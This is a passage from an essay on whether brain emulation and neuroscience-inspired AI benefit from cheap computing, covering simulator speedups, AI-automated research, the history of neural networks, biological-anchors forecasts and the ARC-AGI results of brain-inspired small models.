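| Tracing neurons in images | Errors, compared with neurons that people have corrected | A computer | Hours to days |
| Fitting parameters to existing recordings | Error in the predicted activity | A computer | Hours to days |
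| Finding a learning rule | Match to measured changes in synapses | Living tissue or animals | Hours to months |
| Finding which biological details matter | None agreed | Recordings and a map from the same animal | Months to years |

Progress on the first three tasks should be fast, and there is good evidence that it is. PATHFINDER, for example, greatly reduced tracing errors. Parameter fitting has benefited from automatic differentiation, which AI developers use to calculate how each number in a network affects its error. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer brain simulators include it.

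Automatic differentiation can greatly reduce the computation needed to fit a model. Lappalainen and colleagues had to find 734 unknown parameters for their model of the fly's visual system. Changing each parameter slightly to measure its effect would take 735 runs of the model for every round of adjustments. Automatic differentiation gets the same information with about as much computation as a few runs, less than a hundredth of the total, and the advantage grows with the number of parameters. But the result still depends on the target used for fitting. Some of the fitted fly models detected motion in the wrong direction and scored almost as well as the correct ones.

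Faster algorithms help much less with the last two tasks. A researcher who wants to know whether neuropeptides matter in a circuit has to measure the animal with and without them.

Even when the task is only to run a model faster, brain modellers have less freedom than AI developers. An AI developer can replace an LSTM with a transformer because only the score matters. Brain modellers can't replace the brain's network with an unrelated one that behaves the same way, since that would turn the emulation into a simulation. They can look for a faster way to calculate the same equations, or show that a simpler equation loses nothing important. Changing the architecture, the largest single source of progress in language models, is therefore mostly unavailable to them.

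### Speed gains in neural simulators

The clearest measurements of progress in simulator software come from running the same model on the same machine before and after a change to the program. Jakob Jordan, Susanne Kunkel and colleagues did this in 2018 with NEST, a widely used simulator, on the German supercomputer JUQUEEN. Their network had about 520 million neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 28.5 minutes with the old program and 5.2 minutes with the new one, a speedup of about 5.5 times.

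The old version sent every spike to every part of the computer, and each part then checked whether any of its neurons needed it. In the new version, the parts work out beforehand which of them need which spikes, and each spike goes only to those parts. This improvement required no new knowledge about the brain.

Another common test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2018 NEST ran it about three times slower than real time on a computer cluster. By 2022 the model ran faster than real time on a single server. Even including the effect of better chips, that is perhaps a four- or fivefold gain in four years, which is slower than most estimates for AI algorithms alone. The time needed to set up a network has sometimes fallen more, as in the macaque model by Golosio and colleagues, where it fell twelvefold.

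These gains are useful, but slow simulators were not what delayed emulation of the worm or the fly. Shiu and colleagues' fly model already ran on one processor thread, and its main errors came from biology it left out.

### Threefold a year for ten years

Suppose brain simulators did improve as fast as language models, needing three times less computing each year. After ten years the saving would be

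3^10 ≈ 59,000

A spiking model of the human brain that needs 10^19 FLOP/s today would need about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Two V100 graphics processors, which cost around $20,000 in 2020, have that much raw speed. A spiking model of the roundworm would need about 1,000 operations a second, fewer than the ENIAC computer could do in 1946.

The owner of the two processors would still have no human connectome to load into them. The worm model would still lack neuropeptides and have the wrong signs and strengths for many of its connections.

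### AI that does the neuroscience

There is a modern version of the claim that answers this objection. It says that abundant computing will supply the researchers who make the missing measurements:

1. Computing power and better algorithms produce AI that can do AI research.
2. That AI speeds up its own development until it can do other sciences at least as well as people.
3. The owners of large clusters run many copies, which design experiments, invent instruments, direct laboratory robots and interpret the results.
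4. Neuroscience that would have taken people many decades then takes a few years.

If this happens, emulation will come after advanced AI and depend on it. The argument is much stronger than extending the trend for simulators, because so few people work on brain emulation that even a few thousand competent AI researchers could transform the field.

The second step is the most debated. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI could accelerate its own progress through software alone. If so, AI could become very powerful very quickly even with limited hardware.

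In Epoch AI's analysis, doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Automated research accelerates itself if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's author thinks these estimates understate software progress, which would make r too low. But the estimates also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work, which would make r too high. The author leans towards thinking, without much confidence, that a shortage of computing would prevent an explosive acceleration.

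Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from more recent data, measuring AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of the single scale that Ho and colleagues built. Their model implies that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at 9% per point and about 4-fold at 15%.

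Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the evidence is limited. They call their calculation back-of-the-envelope, and reports of how much AI helps engineers are a weak measure of research output. They think the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They want AI companies to publish direct measurements, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

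The neuroscience argument doesn't strictly depend on this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up with no growth in computing or staff. If companies keep adding both, AI might become good enough to do neuroscience without reaching the threshold, though it would take longer.

A bigger problem for the argument is that AI research differs from laboratory research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI development, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy, and warn that narrow capabilities might improve without broad ones. An automated researcher can learn from the many fixed scores and cheap trials in AI development, but much of neuroscience has neither. Success at writing and testing AI code is therefore only weak evidence that an automated researcher would succeed at experiments on living animals.

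AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is an encouraging example from biology. In 2020 its second version predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. But DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and a regular contest provided an agreed way to score predictions. Brain emulation has no comparable dataset yet, so AI researchers would probably have to collect one first.

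### How long the experiments would take

The MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, suggests that AI could save a lot of time. The programme began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025, but recording, slicing and imaging took a total of about seven months. Some of the remaining time went into building microscopes and learning to handle the tissue, but much of the work was tracing, correcting and analysis, which AI could do faster.

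The possible saving depends on how much of a project is laboratory work. If that share is L, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (L + (1 − L)/s)

If experiments take 20% of the project's time (L = 20%), AI that does the other work ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster. If AI did the other work instantly, the project would still be only five times faster. To speed it up further, AI would also have to shorten the experiments or run them in parallel.

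Many experiments can run in parallel. In the plan by Haspel and colleagues, one automated setup would test each pair of worm neurons only about twice a year, so testing every pair 50 times would take more than 20 years. Twenty-five setups could finish in less than a year. Automated researchers could help build and run them, and the delay here depends mostly on labour and money.

Delays are harder to avoid when each experiment depends on the one before. Twelve memory studies that last a month each take a year if they have to be done in sequence. Researchers also often have to breed animals with new sensors or light-activated proteins before they can record anything. A generation takes about three days in the roundworm, ten days in the fruit fly and ten weeks in the mouse, so a year allows more than a hundred generations of worms but only about five of mice.

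Optimists can reply that better researchers would need fewer rounds of experiments, because they could prepare for several possible results at once, choose more informative experiments, and perhaps learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. Sceptics can answer that nobody knows how many rounds remain, and that light would still scatter in living brain tissue however good the researchers were. Both points seem right. AI as good as the best neuroscientists would probably cut decades from the work on large brains, but there is little basis for saying whether the work would then take two years or twenty.

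The worm would be the first good test because it breeds quickly, its tissue is transparent, and a detailed plan for measuring its neurons already exists. If AI becomes able to run a laboratory and a convincing worm emulation follows within a few years, that would be strong evidence for this version of the claim.

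## Neuroscience-informed AI since computing became cheap

AI that does neuroscience is still mostly a forecast, but AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience since the 1940s. Bostrom expected this borrowing to produce human-level AI soon after computers became fast enough. Very capable AI did follow cheap computing, though it draws less on recent brain research than he expected.

### What AI took from the brain

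Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace artificial neural networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that could compute logical functions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added a way for such networks to learn from feedback. His artificial neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a mistake, each weight changes by

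Δw = η · (correct output − actual output) · x

where η is a small constant. Modern networks still use weighted sums, although their learning rules are more complicated.

The best-documented influence of brain recordings on AI is in computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on neurons in a cat's visual cortex. Some responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, and others to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron, which alternated layers of the two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar design, the convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so a detector five pixels square needs only 25 weights however large the image is. AlexNet, introduced in 2012, was also a convolutional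 network.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes more to experiments on animal behaviour. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food can then learn to value a light that predicts the tone, even if the light has never come with food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted a learning rule that explained this. Their work led to temporal-difference learning, which calculates an error at each moment:

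δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V is the program's estimate of the future reward from a situation, and γ makes distant rewards count for less. The program adjusts V(now) in proportion to δ. When the tone follows the light, r is zero but V(next) is high, so the light gains value.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, the neurons respond to the signal instead, and they fall quiet if the juice fails to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern closely resembled δ. Neuroscientists had therefore found in the brain a rule that AI researchers already had. Hassabis and colleagues reasonably argue that such matches are still useful because they encourage developers to keep working on a method.

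The origins of experience replay are less clear. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games partly by storing past moments of play and training on them again in random order. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory directly inspired this method, in particular the idea that the hippocampus replays recent events so that the cortex can learn them gradually. They cite a 1995 paper for the theory, but Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992.

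### Backpropagation's long wait

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It did not succeed on the scale of AlexNet until 2012, 26 years later.

By a rough calculation, much of that wait was for hardware. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which two graphics cards completed in under a week. The typical AI research machine of the 1980s ran about a million instructions a second, so if each instruction did one operation, the training would have taken about 16,000 years. A good personal computer of 1997 would have needed about 160 years. Better algorithms could not have made up the difference, since even the methods of 2019, which needed 44 times less computing,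 would have taken more than 350 years on the 1980s machine.

The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could in theory have trained AlexNet in four days. But nobody would have given an AI group the whole machine for an idea that most researchers doubted, and developing AlexNet took many training runs. Cheap hardware probably mattered more than the speed of the fastest machines because it let researchers run many experiments that might fail.

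They also needed labelled photographs. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection that dates from 2009 and depended on the internet. AlexNet also used a newer technique, dropout, which randomly switches off some artificial neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the randomness of real neurons. Still, the main learning method had existed for decades, so this is a good example of software held back by hardware.

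Bostrom expected backpropagation to scale badly. The method also requires the error of every output neuron, and he thought it was unclear who would supply the correct answers outside specialised tasks. For AlexNet, people labelled the photographs. Language models avoid most of this work by learning to predict the next word of a text, because the text itself contains the correct answer.

### How much neuroscience went into transformers

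Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central operation is called attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores how relevant word j is to word i with

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the lists. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take an average of the values. This lets the network use information from any earlier word directly.

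Attention had already helped with machine translation in 2014, when it let a network use the relevant words of a sentence instead of compressing the whole sentence into one list of numbers. The Google team justified the transformer by its translation scores and by how well it trained on many processors at once. Developers then found that transformers kept improving as they made them larger and trained them on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers predicted these gains with curves fitted to measurements of AI models, which required no new knowledge of the brain.

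Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, disagree. They say that AI's major leaps all began in neuroscience, and they count attention among them because the cortex also concentrates its processing on relevant information. But Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, described attention in AI as only "loosely inspired" by the brain. They added that AI often relies on decades-old neuroscience findings, and that the two fields exchange ideas far less often than they used to.

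Transformers are less like the brain than the networks they replaced in one respect. The cortex has many recurrent connections, which feed signals back into the circuits they came from. Earlier language networks were also recurrent, but a transformer passes information forward through its layers. Zador and colleagues list this as a weakness of large language models. They may be right, but transformers became the most successful design in AI without recurrence, which is found almost everywhere in the brain.

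Hassabis and colleagues make a more careful case. They accept that AI researchers seem less interested in neuroscience than before, but argue that its ideas still enter AI, often without acknowledgement. Unacknowledged influence is hard to test for. They also count psychology and the study of behaviour as neuroscience, which increases the influence they can credit to the field but doesn't support Bostrom's argument that better instruments would reveal the brain's principles. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a blog post about their review, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) describe neuroscience as an "often overlooked" contribution alongside statistical methods and faster computers.

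Their best example of a recent borrowing is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. Microscope studies had shown that some synapses become less changeable after an animal learns something. The AI method similarly penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Bostrom expected this kind of transfer, with new instruments leading to a new algorithm within a few years. But the method hasn't solved the problem. In 2026, Zador and colleagues still list continual learning among AI's main weaknesses and note that most deployed systems stop learning once their training ends.

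### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced an AI forecast that uses the brain only as a yardstick. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of how much computation it would take to train AI that can do what people do. She assumes that training will produce the software, so developers need enough computing power but do not need to understand how the brain works.

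The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds of life (about 32 years) comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Cotra gave this anchor little weight because AI models learn much less efficiently than children. Some larger anchors are based on the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, which depends on how many examples it would need and whether each would take seconds or years of experience. Another adds up the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that this total treats every animal except roundworms and their relatives as negligible.

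Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly "effective compute" would grow, meaning the computing power companies can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. If AI needs G times more effective compute than developers have, and the amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = log G / log g

Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, not the actual 200% or so. If G is 10 billion, the wait is 18 years at her rate and just under 10 at the actual rate. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate gives about 11 years. In 2025, John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version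 of the model, and the forecast moved to 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is too lenient on Cotra because she got the hard part, estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, seriously wrong. That could be true, but nobody can measure the error until such AI exists and people agree that it does. Even a large error would change the forecast date by only a few years. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, being wrong by a factor of 1,000 about the brain moves the date by about three years. At 3.6-fold a year, the difference is more than five years.

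Cotra's assumption about software has proved more accurate than her predicted date. Developers have mostly trained larger versions of the same kinds of network, as she assumed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued that some new approach would make her calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach had appeared by 2026, although AI began to improve faster at long tasks around 2024, when developers let models use more computing to work through each problem.

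### A test of brain-inspired design

Some developers still hope that copying the brain's organisation will help where larger models struggle. In June 2025 a company in Singapore released a small network that seemed to support this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on three features of the brain: areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and signals loop between them. The model has a fast module, L, and a slow one, H:

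- L updates at every step, using its own last state, the state of H and the puzzle.
- H updates only after several steps of L, using L's latest state.
- After several rounds, the program reads the answer from H.

With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. The result drew millions of views on social media.

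ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, then confirmed in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the model scored 32% on puzzles that weren't available online, which is impressive for such a small model. But when the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the model did almost as well. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop, in which the model feeds its result back into itself to improve it. The loop helped mainly during training, where using it raised the score by more than 15 points even when the finished model had only one attempt.

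ARC Prize also found that the model depended on training with the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on, though it didn't see the test answers. The model identifies each puzzle by a label, so it can't attempt one whose label it hasn't seen in training. It had therefore learned to solve particular puzzles, but there was much less evidence that it had a general method of reasoning.

A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the hierarchy and the biological reasoning. Its Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The table shows the effect of changing one part of either model.

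| Model and test | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model, ARC-AGI-1 | Ordinary transformer instead of two modules | 39% | 35.7% |
| Hierarchical model, ARC-AGI-1 | No outer loop | 39% | 19% |
| Tiny model, hard Sudoku | Two separate networks instead of one | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| Tiny model, hard Sudoku | The hierarchical model's learning shortcut | 87.4% | 56.5% |

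The last row is perhaps the most informative. Wang and colleagues had avoided full backpropagation through their model's repeated steps, partly because they thought the brain was unlikely to learn that way, and instead used a shortcut that involves only the final steps. In the tiny model, replacing this more biologically plausible shortcut with backpropagation through a full round of steps raised the score by 31 points.

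The outer loop is arguably brain-like itself. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that the original model's gains may come largely from recurrence, one of the three principles that model borrowed from neuroscience. But AI researchers have used recurrent networks for decades, and ARC Prize points out that an earlier transformer already had a similar loop. Hierarchy may also help larger models. Adding layers to the tiny model made it worse on new puzzles, and *Mela* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by restoring a neuroscience-based hierarchy.

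Neither model is a small replacement for a large language model. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) notes that the original HRM solved puzzles but couldn't produce open-ended text. HRM also does more computing than its size suggests because it reuses the same layers many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates that it behaves like a 384-layer network. General-purpose models have since overtaken both. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

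### Networks wired like a fly

Developers can also copy a brain's measured wiring instead of its general principles. In 2022 Jacob Morra and Mark Daley tried this with part of a fruit fly's connectome. They used reservoir computing, in which the connections inside a network, usually random, stay fixed and training adjusts only how a program reads the network's activity. In predicting a chaotic series of numbers, networks with fly wiring gave more consistent results than random ones, and in some comparisons they were also more accurate.

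This suggests that the fly's wiring has some useful structure, but the result is modest and covers only one task. A stricter comparison would give every artificial neuron the same number of connections as in the fly and shuffle only its partners. If the fly's wiring still did better, the advantage would have to come from which neurons connect to which. The hobby projects of September 2026 can't settle this because, as Mineault observed, training around the connectome accounted for most of the performance in many of them.

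An earlier algorithm based on the fly brain did not require a detailed map of its wiring. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha studied how flies tell smells apart and turned the process into a method for finding similar items in large databases. It beat a standard method on several tests. In the fly, signals from about 50 types of neuron spread to 2,000 others, each of which samples about six inputs, and inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%. The sampling looks close to random, so the general design was useful without the details of particular connections.

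There is also reason to expect little from fly wiring in general AI. Mineault points out that a fly's wiring determines much of what its circuits do, including a ring of neurons that acts as a compass and visual circuits specialised for flight. In the mammalian cortex, learning plays a larger role. A good learning rule would probably be more useful than a fly's compass for building a program that writes software.

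### What leading systems can do

By late 2026 the best AI systems can write and correct software, pass professional examinations and solve some open problems in mathematics. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Zador and colleagues say that no existing robotic system can separate eggs and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

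Bostrom's forecast about timing looks good, though people still dispute whether any system has reached human level. Supercomputers passed his higher estimate of the brain's computing power in 2018, and AI became widely useful within a few years. But developers used backpropagation and didn't have to discover how the brain learns.

Training AI still takes far more energy than human learning does. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That would power a human brain, at 20 watts, for about 5,700 years, while children learn to talk within a few years. The brain evidently has methods that AI lacks, and neuroscience may yet reveal them. Developers built current AI systems without those methods, by using far more data and electricity.
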